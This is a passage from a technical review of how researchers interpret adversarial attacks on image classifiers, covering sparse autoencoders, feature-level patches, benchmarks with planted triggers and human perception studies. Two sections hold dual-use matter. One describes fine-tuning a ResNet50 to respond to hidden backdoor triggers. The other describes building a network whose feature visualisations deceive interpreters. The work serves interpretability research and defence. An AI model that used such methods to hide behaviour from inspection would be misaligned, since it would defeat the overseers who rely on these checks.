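They also report that the components depend on the target class and hardly at all on the source class. For ResNet50 attacks aimed at "taxi", there were 63 components, three for each combination of seven source classes and three attack methods. Roughly two-thirds of them fell into two groups of about 20 similar directions each, which included components from attacks that started from vehicles, animals and fruit.

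The method may exaggerate this independence from the source class. It can't handle negative numbers, so Mikriukov and colleagues set every negative entry in the change to zero before they extracted the components. This removes whatever the attack suppressed, which probably includes the evidence for "fire truck" when the original image shows a fire truck. The source class appears with a minus sign in the formula of Stevinson and colleagues.

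Their layers are also close to the output, where any image labelled "taxi" needs a high score for that class. A useful control would be to extract components from the difference between clean taxis and clean fire trucks. If those matched the attack's components, the attack would have pushed the representation towards that of an ordinary taxi. Otherwise, it would have produced the same label by changing the representation in a different way.

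### Counting sparse features in attacked images

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are designed to separate features that share dimensions. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, describe the basic version, which turns a representation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, z, and then rebuilds x from that list:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc),  x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

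Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖z‖₁

The ReLU sets negative values to zero. The first term of the loss penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises lists with many active features. Some of the resulting features are easy to name. In a late layer of the image encoder DINOv2, Olson and colleagues found features that matched whole groups of ImageNet classes, such as whales, woodwind instruments and warships. Such matches were rare, with 479 among 491,520 features across the encoder's layers, but the same number of random directions produced only 6.

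A researcher could identify the features that an attack exploited by running the SAE on the clean and attacked versions of a photograph and listing the features whose strengths changed. The researcher would then name each feature based on the ordinary photographs that activate it most.

In the example with three features in two dimensions, this procedure would give the same result for both attacks. The SAE is trained to use as few features as possible, so it would represent the clean input as 0.1 of feature 3 and the attacked one as 0.3 of feature 3. This matches the attack that raised feature 3 but not the one that lowered the other two. SAEs work best when few features are present, and an attack that makes small changes to many features breaks that condition.

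Gorton and Lewis predicted that images altered by attacks that exploit interference would activate more SAE features than clean images. They tested this on ResNet18 with 100,000 clean images and 100,000 attacked ones. The table gives the average number of active features at successive stages of the network.

| Stage | Clean | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36.0 | 46.2 | 40.4 |
| layer1 | 32.9 | 42.4 | 42.1 |
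| layer2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 75.9 |
| layer3 | 72.8 | 75.0 | 101.5 |
| layer4 | 126.0 | 128.1 | 351.4 |

PGD nearly triples the number at the last stage, while FGSM raises it by less than 2%. In the original version of the paper, a bug in the code for the chart of these results exaggerated the gap between clean and attacked images. Gorton and Lewis corrected it in September 2025.

The PGD result fits their prediction but has another possible explanation. An SAE trained on ordinary images has no dictionary entries for a very unusual representation, so it may need many poorly fitting features to rebuild one. The count would rise because the representation is unusual, whether or not the attack exploited interference. Counting the features in the same way for images with random noise, and for attacked images that kept their correct label, would help separate the two explanations.

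Gorton and Lewis also used SAEs to compare standard and robust versions of ResNet18. For a fixed number of active features, the SAEs rebuilt the robust networks' representations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis interpret this as a sign of less superposition and say they have no other explanation, but robust networks may also discard fine detail, so that their representations vary in fewer ways and are easier to rebuild. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much superposition contributes to attacks without a way to change it in a real network.

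Stevinson and colleagues did include random noise in an exploratory study of CLIP. They took 10,000 photographs that CLIP classified correctly before an attack and incorrectly after it, and replaced the representation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction of it. At layers 2, 5 and 8, CLIP still classified 99% of the clean images correctly, but only 1 to 2% of the attacked ones. At layer 11, the figures were 86% and 11%. Results for the noisy images were similar to those for the clean ones. So the SAE's features retain most of what makes the attack work. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders* (Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal, 2026) found that inserting an SAE gave more protection in language models, cutting the median success rate of one attack from 55% to 19% across six models.

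### Checking what a sparse feature responds to

A list of changed features is only as informative as the features' names, and the usual way of naming them can mislead. Vision transformers divide an image into patches, and researchers often name a feature after whatever appears in the patches where it is most active. But these networks mix information from across the image, so the cause of the activation may be elsewhere in the image. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) describe a CLIP feature they call "Despair". In one image, it was most active on a patch of background floor, but spilled pills and a frowning face together caused the activation.

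Their method, CaFE, traces a feature's activity back through the network and scores each patch by its contribution. To check the scores, they added patches to a blank image, starting with the highest-scoring. The feature recovered faster this way than when they started with the patches where it had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 features at each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a feature was active and what drove it were rare in early layers but affected about 14% of the features at layer 22.

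Han and colleagues worked with ordinary photographs, where a feature called "whale" normally responds to a whale. After an attack, a faint pattern may activate the same feature with no whale in the image, and the feature's name would then describe the model's error rather than its cause. A variant of their test could start from the clean photograph instead of a blank image and swap in attacked patches one by one. If a few patches were enough to activate the feature, they would show where the attack entered, but if it took most of the image, the name would be of little help.

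Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-SAE*, instead choose the names first. They train part of an SAE to score concepts such as "beard", using labels from a vision-language model and outlines from a segmentation model. The rest of the SAE captures whatever these concepts leave out. The SAE can turn edited scores back into a representation, so researchers can change a concept's score and see how the classifier responds.

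The scores do change under attack. Ding and colleagues measured their entropy, which is high when many scores are near the middle and the SAE doesn't clearly mark concepts as present or absent. On photographs of celebrities, FGSM raised the average entropy at one layer of a vision transformer from 0.223 to 0.379. On ImageNet the effect was smaller and inconsistent: entropy fell from 0.225 to 0.171 at the first layer and rose slightly at most of the others. Even so, a detector based on entropy did better than six existing methods at recognising FGSM images. Entropy can show that the concepts have been disturbed, but not which of them caused the wrong label.

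They came closer to a causal test with photographs of men that a classifier had labelled as female through ordinary error, not an attack. When they raised the scores for "beard" and "Adam's apple" to the maximum and passed the edited representation on, the classifier often changed its answer to male. This shows that the classifier uses these concepts, but not that a missing beard caused the error, because a strong enough push towards "male" could outweigh almost any cause. A better test for an attack would reset each concept only to its value in the clean photograph and compare the effect with that of resetting unrelated concepts.

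Even that test could miss the cause, because a small perturbation often consists of textures or patterns spread across the whole image. Ding and colleagues note that their method suits objects with a clear outline and is harder to apply to such patterns.

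## Testing an explanation by building a new attack from it

An image that seems to show what a classifier responds to is only a guess until someone tests it by predicting a new mistake. If coloured circles next to a bee make a network label the photograph "fly", then pasting in a real object with coloured circles should do the same, which anyone can check. This is a demanding form of the intervention test because the tester has to describe the feature in words and choose an ordinary object that no attacker has adjusted, and the prediction can fail.

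### From coloured circles to a traffic light

Casper, Nadeau and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools*, ran this test on a ResNet50. Because ordinary perturbations give a person nothing to describe, the researchers left the pixels alone and changed the latents of BigGAN, the internal numbers from which this generator draws its picture. In the main version, the generator draws a patch, a visible square that covers a sixteenth of the photograph. The attack searches for the change δ to the latents that minimises

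E[ L( A(x, δ, t, l), y ) + R ]

Here A is the photograph x with the patch pasted in at a random place l, after a random distortion t such as blurring or rotation. L is the classifier's loss for the target class y, and R penalises fine patterns. E is the average over many photographs, distortions and places, so the patch can't depend on the details of one photograph.

For photographs of bees with "fly" as the target class, the patches showed coloured circles, whereas an ordinary patch attack on the pixels gave fine patterns with no coherent object. Casper and colleagues thought the circles looked like a traffic light, so they pasted a picture of one into a photograph of a bee. The network's answer changed from "bee" with 55% confidence to "fly" with 97%.

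Few people would guess this from what flies look like. The researchers also generated images that activate the network's "fly" output as strongly as possible, and little in them resembled a traffic light. They had trained the patch on photographs of bees, so it could show which features make this network classify a bee as a fly, and flies need not have those features.

### How many of the predictions came true

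The 2021 paper shows four attacks with pasted objects. In one, a blue object made the network label Indian elephants as African ones. The weakest pastes a bee into photographs of traffic lights to get the label "fly". A bee looks like a fly anyway, and *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (Casper, Li and colleagues, 2023) later stated that these examples did not produce the target label, so three of the four published predictions worked. The 2021 paper doesn't report how many other pairs of classes the researchers tried.

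It is also unclear how often each attack worked. The researchers tested each one on 50 photographs but show and average only the six in which confidence in the target class rose most. For each of the three successful attacks, they let themselves try up to ten natural pictures. If one picture in 20 had the desired effect by luck, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one of ten would work.

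Anything pasted into the photograph may also hide part of the bee, which could lead the network to predict a similar insect. Pasting in random objects of the same size would show how much of the effect comes from covering the bee. Some studies of sparse features include a similar control. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026), for example, compares suppressing a chosen feature with suppressing a random one.

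Carter and colleagues had already used pasted objects in their *Activation Atlas* (2019). According to the 2021 paper, they built a collection of visual features and compared those the network assigned to the source class with those it assigned to the target class. The differences suggested objects to paste. Casper and colleagues compared their patches with a simpler method inspired by the atlas. This method generates images that strongly activate the output for each class, and it suggested neither the traffic light nor the blue object. The atlas may not share this weakness, since it had led to three successful attacks.

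### Searching for the object automatically

When people choose the objects by eye, hindsight can influence the choice. The 2023 paper automates this step with a method called SNAFUE. It first makes ten adversarial patches with the generator and records the classifier's representation of each one just before the output. It then searches 265,457 natural images for the 300 with the most similar representations, leaving out any that the classifier associates with the target class. It pastes these 300 images into photographs of the source class and keeps the ten that work best. A person then only has to describe what the ten have in common.

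Casper and colleagues ran SNAFUE on nine pairs of ImageNet classes for which earlier papers had reported successful pasted-object attacks, including the three from the *Activation Atlas*. It found working pictures for all nine, and in most cases they resembled the objects people had chosen. Casper and colleagues used a ResNet-18, while the 2021 attacks had used a ResNet-50, so some of these associations are probably not specific to one network. But the nine pairs were all known successes, so this result doesn't measure how often such predictions work in general.

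In a wider search, the researchers took each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes as a source and used the five classes that the network most often confused with it as targets. These 5,000 pairs produced 50,000 natural pictures, of which 6.9% worked on at least half of the source photographs. Pictures cut from the middle of target-class photographs and screened in the same way did so 10.4% of the time. An object that merely shares a feature with the patch was therefore somewhat less effective than a piece of the target itself.

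Attacks between unrelated classes were much harder. The researchers tried to make the network classify photographs of clothing as traffic-related objects, such as fire engines and street signs. The generated patches usually fooled the network on more than half of the photographs, but only one of 1,000 natural pictures did so. They see this as a limit of either SNAFUE or pasted objects in general.

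Another possibility is that the generated patches work partly through patterns that nobody can name and that natural pictures with similar visible content lack. Casper and colleagues themselves note that a patch may influence the network through "hidden motifs". Figures from the 2021 paper support this. Pictures of the target class, pasted in at the size of a patch, gave the target an average confidence of only 0.24%. The ten best of 100 generated patches averaged 31%, even after the researchers printed them and photographed them beside everyday objects. A picture of the target is thus far weaker than a good adversarial patch, even though many of the patches look like something else. The coloured circles may therefore explain only part of why the bee patch works.

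### Whether people can find a planted trigger

Nobody has a list of the mistakes an ordinary network makes, so it is hard to know whether an image fails to show one. In 2023, Casper and colleagues dealt with this by planting the mistakes themselves. They fine-tuned a ResNet50 on ImageNet with a small share of altered or mislabelled images, which taught it to respond to twelve triggers. Four triggers were small pictures pasted into the photograph, such as a smiley face that produced the label "bullfrog". Four were styles applied to the whole image, such as wood grain. The other four were ordinary objects in the scene, such as a fork, which produced the label "cicada".

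They then used nine methods to make images meant to reveal the triggers, giving each method the target labels. TABOR searches for a localised pattern that produces the label. Feature visualisation searches for an image that activates part of the network as strongly as possible, either the output for the class or inner neurons that support it. For each of these two targets, they tried building the image from waves (Fourier) and drawing it with a small network (CPPN), which makes four methods. The other four were an ordinary patch attack on pixels, the 2021 method, a version of it that fine-tunes the whole generator, and SNAFUE.

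For each method, 100 people looked at ten images per trigger and picked the trigger from eight options. Random guessing would be correct 12.5% of the time. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. The averages for each kind of trigger were calculated from the published results for individual triggers.

| Method | Pasted pictures | Styles | Objects in the scene | All twelve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
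| TABOR | 20 | 27 | 9 | 18 |
| Inner neurons, Fourier | 11 | 18 | 7 | 12 |
| Class output, Fourier | 12 | 13 | 11 | 12 |
| Inner neurons, CPPN | 29 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Class output, CPPN | 62 | 6 | 45 | 37 |
| Patch attack on pixels | 48 | 18 | 25 | 30 |
| Generator latents (2021 method) | 51 | 12 | 80 | 47 |
| Fine-tuned generator | 42 | 13 | 71 | 42 |
| SNAFUE | 29 | 10 | 77 | 39 |
| Images from all nine methods | 58 | 8 | 81 | 49 |

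People can learn something useful from such images, at least when the trigger is an object. The generator and SNAFUE worked best when the trigger was an object in the scene, with about three-quarters of people's answers correct.

The image prior made a large difference. Both class-output methods look for an image that activates the same output, but the average was 12% when the image was made of waves and 37% when a small network generated it. *Announcing the CNN Interpretability Competition*, which invited researchers to try the same benchmark, predicts that methods with strong priors will do well because people can recognise the benchmark's triggers. The benchmark therefore favours priors that would hurt performance if the trigger were a faint texture.

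A strong prior can also lead people to the wrong answer. For the fork, 98 of 100 people answered correctly with images from the 2021 method, but only one did with images from the fine-tuned generator. That is far below chance, so something in the generator's images must have led people to another option. Without the other results, nobody looking at those images would have known they were misleading.

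No method was reliable for styles. TABOR scored highest, at 27%, but its images were essentially noise, which the researchers suspect happened to resemble the right answer more than the alternatives. They also expect real mistakes to be harder to find than planted ones, because planting tends to create an unusually strong link between the trigger and the label.

Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024) report in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* that one entry, a modified version of the fine-tuned generator, beat the 49% record, though style triggers remained unsolved. Entrants also had to find four secret triggers, which were objects in the scene (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). Two of the five entries, the record-setting generator and TextCAVs, identified all four. TextCAVs made no images and instead ranked words by how strongly the network responded to the concepts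 they name. Both entries compared the behavior of the network with the triggers to that of an ordinary ImageNet network. Nobody has such a reference network for the weaknesses that an ordinary classifier picks up in training.

### Feature visualisations that mislead

Feature visualisations resemble the reconstructions in earlier sections, because both come from a search for an image with a given effect on the network. Experiments using psychologists' methods give some idea of how well people understand the visualisations. Borowski and colleagues titled their study after its result, *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. *Don't trust your eyes* (Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2023) cites it as one of several studies in which people often struggled to understand the visualisations.

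Geirhos and colleagues asked whether the images are accurate at all. They first built a network designed to deceive. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to donuts. They trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a natural photograph and 0 for any image that a visualisation search produces along the way, and then built a new unit that amounts to

A = ReLU( D − kE ) + ReLU( F − k(1 − E) )

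where k is very large. On a photograph, the first term vanishes and A responds to feathers. During a visualisation search, the second term vanishes and the image becomes a donut. They did this for every unit in the last layer of Inception-V1, the network also known as GoogLeNet, and its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. With another method, they gave all 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 nearly the same visualisation, and accuracy didn't change at all.

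This deception requires control of the network, which they concede may rarely be realistic. Their check on an unaltered Inception-V1 is more relevant here, and it resembles a round-trip test with controls. They fed visualisations of each class back into the network and measured how closely the activations at each layer correlated with those of photographs of that class. They scaled the result as

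s = ( r_v − r_d ) / ( r_s − r_d )

where r_v is the correlation between a visualisation and photographs of its class, r_s is that between two photographs of the same class, and r_d is that between photographs of different classes. A score of 1 means that the network processes the visualisation like a photograph of its class, and 0 means that it might as well be a photograph of anything. Scores stayed near 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

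They conclude that these visualisations don't explain how a network processes natural images. We need a different comparison for an attack, because an attacked photograph may itself take an unusual path through the network. A decoded picture of the attack should produce activations similar to the attacked photograph's at every layer, and more similar than those produced by a clean photograph of the target class. None of the decoders discussed so far has been tested this way.

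Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well such images let us predict a unit's values. Suppose we know which images give a unit f its highest and lowest values, and we know those values, f_max and f_min. If we predict the midpoint for every other image, we are never wrong by more than (f_max − f_min)/2. Their theorem shows that, for neural networks in general, no way of interpreting the two images can guarantee a smaller error, because units that share those two images can give very different values for the others.

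The earlier worked example, with one patch and 100 faint pixels, shows how this can happen. The classifier adds up all 101 values. If each value can range from −1 to 1, the highest output is 101, when every value is 1, and the lowest is −101, when every value is −1. A second classifier that gives the patch a weight of 91 and each faint pixel a weight of 0.1 reaches the same highest and lowest outputs on the same two images, so the visualisations of the two classifiers are identical. On a typical image of class +1, lowering each faint pixel by 0.06 changes the first classifier's prediction by taking its output from 3 to −3, but only takes the second's output from 91.2 to 90.6, which leaves its prediction unchanged.

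The theorem is about what visualisations can guarantee, so they may still often be informative in practice. In the benchmark, 97 of 100 people recognised the smiley face from images made for the class output. Geirhos and colleagues accept that visualisations are useful, but recommend using them to explore a network rather than to confirm a hypothesis about it, and always with other evidence such as real example images.

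Tagade and Rumbelow tried to improve these images with Prototype Generation, a competition entry that uses a very weak prior and is designed to generate images that produce more natural activations when fed back into the network. It identified three of the four secret triggers, although features of the real target class tended to obscure the planted ones.

The bee experiment already follows the advice of Geirhos and colleagues. The patch only suggested a hypothesis, and the evidence came from running the network on a photograph containing a real traffic light.

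### Attacks with no object to paste

A reconstruction of a small-perturbation attack often shows the target class, which makes the pasting test less informative. In the mountain lion example, the test would be to paste a mountain lion's face onto the Siamese cat. If the label changed, we would learn only that the classifier can recognise a mountain lion. Pasting in the traffic light was informative because a traffic light isn't part of a fly. In other experiments in the 2021 paper, Casper and colleagues penalised patches that resembled the target class.

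The pasted object can also flip the label when the attack used a different feature. Suppose the classifier in the worked example gives the patch a weight of 4, so a typical image of class +1 has a z of 4 + 2 = 6. An attacker lowers each faint pixel by 0.09, which takes z to −3, and a least-squares decoder draws a reversed patch. Someone who trusts this picture pastes a reversed patch onto the clean image, z falls to −2, and the label flips as predicted. The explanation correctly identifies a feature the classifier uses, but the attack didn't change that feature. Testing corrections on the attacked image would reveal the error, because the label returns only when the faint pixels are raised again.

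If the attack used a faint texture across the whole image, there may be no feature to name. The closest case in the benchmark is the style triggers, which also affect the whole image. People did little better than guess on these, even though the triggers are easy to see and produced the planted label between 82% and 100% of the time. Features too faint to see would probably be even harder to identify.

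A researcher who cannot name the feature can still use the pattern itself to make predictions. They could extract a pattern from one set of attacked photographs, add it to new ones, and compare its effect with that of random noise and of patterns made for other target classes. If the pattern works on the new photographs, it contains something general about how the network recognises the target class. Ilyas and colleagues tested a similar prediction with their relabelled data set, but on a newly trained classifier.

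However, PGD computes each perturbation for a single photograph, and that perturbation may have little effect on others. In that case, only an intervention on the attacked photograph can test the explanation.

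## What people can and cannot see in adversarial images

The simplest way to study an attack is to look at the attacked image, or at the perturbation on its own. To make a faint perturbation visible, researchers often multiply each value by ten, add 128 so that "no change" appears as mid-grey, and clip the results to the range 0 to 255. All changes of more than about 13 brightness levels then look equally extreme.

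Amplifying an adversarial perturbation often doesn't help people see meaningful features in it. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* that people can't recognise any meaningful structure in the amplified perturbation that made a classifier label a panda a "gibbon". Some researchers think that such perturbations do contain recognisable features, but that these are too faint to see in a single perturbation. Others have tested whether attacked images influence people's answers even when the change looks like noise.

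### Accumulating a perturbation until a pattern appears

Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2020), in *Attack to Explain Deep Representation*, built an attack that is meant to show what a standard classifier has learned about a class. Akhtar, Jalwana and colleagues (2021), in *Attack to Fool and Explain Deep Networks*, extended it. The attack looks for a single pattern p that works on many images at once:

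P( K(I + p) = t ) ≥ γ,  with ‖p‖ ≤ η

Here K is the classifier, I is an image drawn at random, t is the target label, γ is the required success rate (0.8) and η is the size limit (10, similar to that of ordinary attacks). The researchers use 256 ImageNet photographs, none from the target class. Each step moves p in the direction that raises the target's average probability across the photographs, then cuts p back to the limit.

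Every 50 steps, they also refine the pattern p. They feed p itself into the classifier's convolutional layers to make a rough map of where these layers respond most, then multiply p by five in those places and set it to zero everywhere else.

With VGG-16, the patterns show recognisable parts of the target class, such as nails. Other networks also assign these patterns to the target class with high confidence. The refinement can't be the only cause of these features, because similar ones appeared when the attack had no refinement and no size limit. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that adversarial perturbations consist of features that people can understand, in a primitive form.

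But the accumulated pattern may differ from the perturbation in an ordinary attack, which only has to work on one photograph. Suppose each ordinary perturbation has a part shared by all photographs and a part, ten times as long, that varies at random between them. Averaging over 256 photographs leaves the shared part unchanged and shrinks the random part by a factor of √256, or 16. The random part is then only about 0.6 times as long as the shared part, even though the shared part accounts for only about 1% of the squared length of any single perturbation.

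That 1% might account for most of an ordinary attack's effect, or almost none of it. One could test this by subtracting the accumulated pattern's contribution from ordinary PGD perturbations and checking whether what remains still fools the network. Akhtar and colleagues argue that a perturbation made for one image is a poor guide to the classifier's general character. Their pattern is therefore better evidence of what VGG-16 associates with nails than of how an attacker fooled it on a particular photograph.

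The patterns made without a size limit are less like an ordinary attack. For MobileNet-V2, changing 95% of the labels took perturbations with an average Euclidean length between about 3,600 and 7,400, depending on the classes. At this network's usual input size, that is roughly 9 to 19 brightness levels per colour value. One or two levels are often enough to fool a standard network on a single photograph.

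In another of their experiments, closer to an ordinary attack, they computed one perturbation for each of ten pairs of classes, such as ostrich and zebra, and changed no colour value by more than 15 levels. These perturbations made ResNet-50 give the target label to an average of 79.6% of new photographs of the source class. The network must therefore respond to something that works across many photographs. The perturbations also produced the target label for 31.1% of photographs from other classes, even though the researchers had designed the attack to avoid this.

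### Why attacks on robust classifiers are easier to read

Perturbations against robust classifiers often look like the target class even when they are not accumulated. Akhtar and colleagues credit *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* with this observation.

A linear classifier with pixels xᵢ and weights wᵢ shows how this can happen. Adversarial training subtracts the most that an attacker with limit ε can take from the true class's score, and tries to keep the remainder high:

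y · Σ wᵢxᵢ − ε · Σ |wᵢ|

In the worked example with one patch and 100 faint pixels, giving a faint pixel a weight of 1 adds 0.02 to the score on average but lets the attacker subtract 0.06, so the classifier does better in training if it ignores the pixel. The same weight on the patch adds 1 and lets the attacker subtract 0.06, so the classifier keeps using the patch.

The attacker follows a gradient proportional to the weights. With the standard classifier, this gradient spreads over all 101 values. With the robust one, it is zero except at the patch, so an amplified perturbation would show only the patch. Similarly, in photographs, an attack on a robust classifier has to change things that people notice, while an attack on a standard classifier can combine many faint patterns that together look like noise.

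With a larger size limit, the target class can take over the whole picture. Akhtar and colleagues attacked a robust ResNet starting from blurry random images, and the results looked like pictures of the target class. (Attacks on capsule networks that resembled the target class also had to get past a decoder, so they are weaker evidence for this account.)

### Flashing attacked images at people

Elsayed and colleagues tested whether attacks designed to fool neural networks also mislead people who see an image only briefly. They attacked ten ImageNet classifiers at once, because a perturbation that fools many networks is more likely to fool another system. To imitate the eye, they added a layer that blurs the image away from its centre. They let each pixel change by at most 32 brightness levels, which is enough to notice but too little to change what the picture shows.

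The 38 participants saw each image for 63 milliseconds, or 71 in some sessions, followed by a series of random patterns. They then pressed one of two buttons to classify the image, for example as "cat" or "dog". They made more mistakes on attacked images than on clean images or control images, to which the researchers had added the same perturbation upside down. The flipped perturbation was equally strong, but it changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time.

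Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) report what appears to be the same experiment, with the same numbers of participants, in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*. They report an error rate 4 to 9 percentage points higher than in the control. The effect size (Cohen's d, the difference divided by the standard deviation) was a moderate 0.66.

The extra mistakes could mean that the perturbation hid part of the animal. Veerabadran and colleagues gave 50 other people unlimited time to tell cats from dogs, and these people still misclassified 13.5% of attacked images, compared with 8.9% of controls. The researchers accept that some of the original effect may come from hiding parts of the image.

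Another condition in the 2018 study avoids this problem because neither answer was correct. In a session about cats and dogs, for instance, people might see an aeroplane that the researchers had perturbed towards "dog". Hiding parts of the aeroplane would not favour one animal over the other, yet people chose the attack's target more often than chance for all three pairs of classes (cat and dog, spider and snake, broccoli and cabbage).

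The perturbation therefore contained something that made people as well as networks more likely to answer "dog", but we don't know what it was. Elsayed and colleagues noticed changes to edges and textures, but they say they ran no controlled experiments on how the attack works. In the one cat photograph they used to explore this, the image looked less like a dog when they attacked fewer networks. An ordinary attack on a single network may therefore contain much less that people can respond to.

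### Guessing the machine's label

In *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, Zhou and Firestone (2019) set no such limit on viewing time. In most of their eight experiments, they asked people to guess which label a machine had given to an image. Many were "fooling" images, abstract patterns that a network confidently labels as an object, such as a bagel. Others were digits, photographs or 3D objects with visible perturbations. Each experiment had about 200 participants, except the one with 3D objects, which had 400.

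Zhou and Firestone mainly report the number of people who agreed with the network more often than chance. They conclude that human intuition is a reliable guide to how machines classify such images. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, reanalysed the data and calculated the average share of images on which people and the network agreed. The table combines the two sets of figures.

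| Images and choice | People above chance | Average agreement | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, network's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, network's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "guess the machine's label" | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels, "what is this?" | 90% | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Images like television static, eight to choose from | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
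| Perturbed digits | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
| Photographs with a small patch of noise | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| 3D objects with altered textures | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Many people can count as agreeing with the network even if each of them matches it on only a few images. With 48 images and 48 labels, someone guessing at random will match the network about once. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as agreeing with the network, along with half of those who had exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculate that 45% of people guessing at random would count as agreeing under this rule. Of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels, none agreed with the network on even half of the images.

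Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, 200 people chose among four labels for each of ten fooling images. When the other three labels were random, people picked the network's label 49.8% of the time. When the researchers chose other labels that also suited the image, agreement fell to 28.5%, just above the 25% expected from guessing. For example, one image that the network labelled "volcano" contained a bright orange curve, so the researchers offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other options.

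The choice of image also mattered. For each of ten classes, the researchers took five fooling images and had people choose the most and least typical. Agreement with the network was well above chance for the most typical images but below chance for the least typical, even though the network was equally confident about both. In another experiment, they made noise-like images that fooled AlexNet or ResNet-18, and people did no better than chance on any of them.

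These results show that average agreement depends heavily on an experiment's design, and this applies to the experiment by Dujmović and colleagues too. They chose competing labels by eye for their plausibility, which partly explains the low agreement. In a similar experiment with images that fooled at least nine of ten networks, agreement was well above chance when the other labels were random but below chance when they were plausible.

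### What a choice between labels can show

A calculation shows how much the answer options matter. Suppose a person sees only that an image contains something orange and curved, and that 50 of the 1,000 ImageNet labels fit this description, including the network's label. The person rules out the labels that don't fit and guesses among the rest.

| Options | Expected agreement with the network |
|---|---|
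| Network's label and three random labels | 93% |
| Network's label and three others that fit | 25% |
| All 1,000 labels | 2% |

The person sees the same thing in each case. A score above chance shows that the image helps people rule out some of the options, but not that they can recognise the target class. The classifier picks "volcano" from all 1,000 labels with more than 99% confidence, so it must be using more than a feature that fits 50 of those labels equally well.

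A person who picks the right label every time may still be responding to a different feature from the one the network uses. For example, an image that people and the network both label "volcano" may contain an orange curve and a faint texture. If people rely on the curve and the network relies on the texture, they agree for different reasons. Changing the curve's colour would test this. If people then stopped choosing "volcano" but the network did not, the colour would explain only the human answers.

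Zhou and Firestone acknowledge that people probably didn't recognise most of the images spontaneously. They compare the task to seeing a dog in a cloud, where the cloud resembles a dog but doesn't appear to be one. A classifier's output can't show this distinction, because it is only the best match from a list of labels. This is a good reason not to treat the label "volcano" as proof that the classifier "sees" a volcano, but it doesn't explain the classifier's high confidence.

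They also doubt that people could see a gibbon in the attacked panda, even if forced to choose between labels. They suggest that the reason may be the limits of human eyesight rather than a difference in how people and networks recognise objects. Dujmović and colleagues reply that some attacks change an object's colour or pose, which people can see but ignore when they name the object. Both explanations may be right, for different attacks. Eyesight could easily be the main obstacle when a perturbation is only one or two brightness levels.

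### Small biases in people's choices

Veerabadran and colleagues tested attacks closer to those that usually concern researchers. They limited the perturbations to 2, 4, 8 or 16 brightness levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered copies of the same photograph side by side. In one experiment, with 389 people, both copies might show an omelette, one perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". People chose the copy that looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials and more like a truck in others.

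In this design, recognising the object doesn't help people pick the answer that matches the attack, because both copies show the same object. A general preference for the sharper or more distorted copy doesn't help either, because the matching answer depends on the question.

At the smallest limit, people's choices matched the attack 52% of the time. The difference from chance was statistically reliable but small (Cohen's d = 0.18). A network not used to make the perturbations matched the attack 85.3% of the time. If people followed the perturbation on some trials and guessed on the others, 52% would mean they followed it on 4% of trials. The same calculation gives 71% for the network.

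Such perturbations therefore mean something to people, but a bias of two percentage points across hundreds of people doesn't help anyone explain an attack by looking at the perturbed image. A participant who chose the copy perturbed towards "cat" may have been unable to say what was cat-like about it.

The strength of the edges in a perturbation may affect what people see. A further experiment, with 396 people and a limit of 16, compared attacks made with a convolutional network to attacks made with a vision transformer. People more often chose the transformer's images as closer to the target class (Cohen's d = 0.91), and the transformer's perturbations contained stronger edges. People also tended to choose the image whose perturbation had stronger edges, but the correlation was only 0.16. Edge strength alone also can't explain why people could tell an attack towards "cat" from one towards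 "truck".

### Images that only the network recognises

An adversarial example looks the same as the original to people but different to the network. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues studied the opposite case in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (2023). A model metamer is an image that produces nearly the same representation as a photograph at a chosen layer, whatever it looks like to people. The researchers used inversion by search to make metamers, starting from random noise with no image prior. They accepted a metamer only if its representation and the photograph's matched far better than those of unrelated photographs, and the network gave the metamer and the photograph the same label.

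In each experiment, about 20 people sorted the images into 16 categories. For ten standard visual networks, people's accuracy fell as the researchers moved to deeper layers and was close to chance at the last ones. The networks classified the same images about as well as they classified ordinary photographs. The results were similar for networks trained without labels and for networks trained to rely less on texture.

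Feather and colleagues made the metamers of one standard network easier to recognise by adding a smoothness prior to the search. They avoided such priors elsewhere because these priors hide the difference between the network and human vision.

Adversarial training improved recognition of the metamers more than the prior did, although metamers from the deepest layers were still harder to recognise than photographs. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have the same benefit, so practice on noisy images alone doesn't explain the improvement. This fits the explanation that adversarial training removes features that small, targeted changes can reverse.

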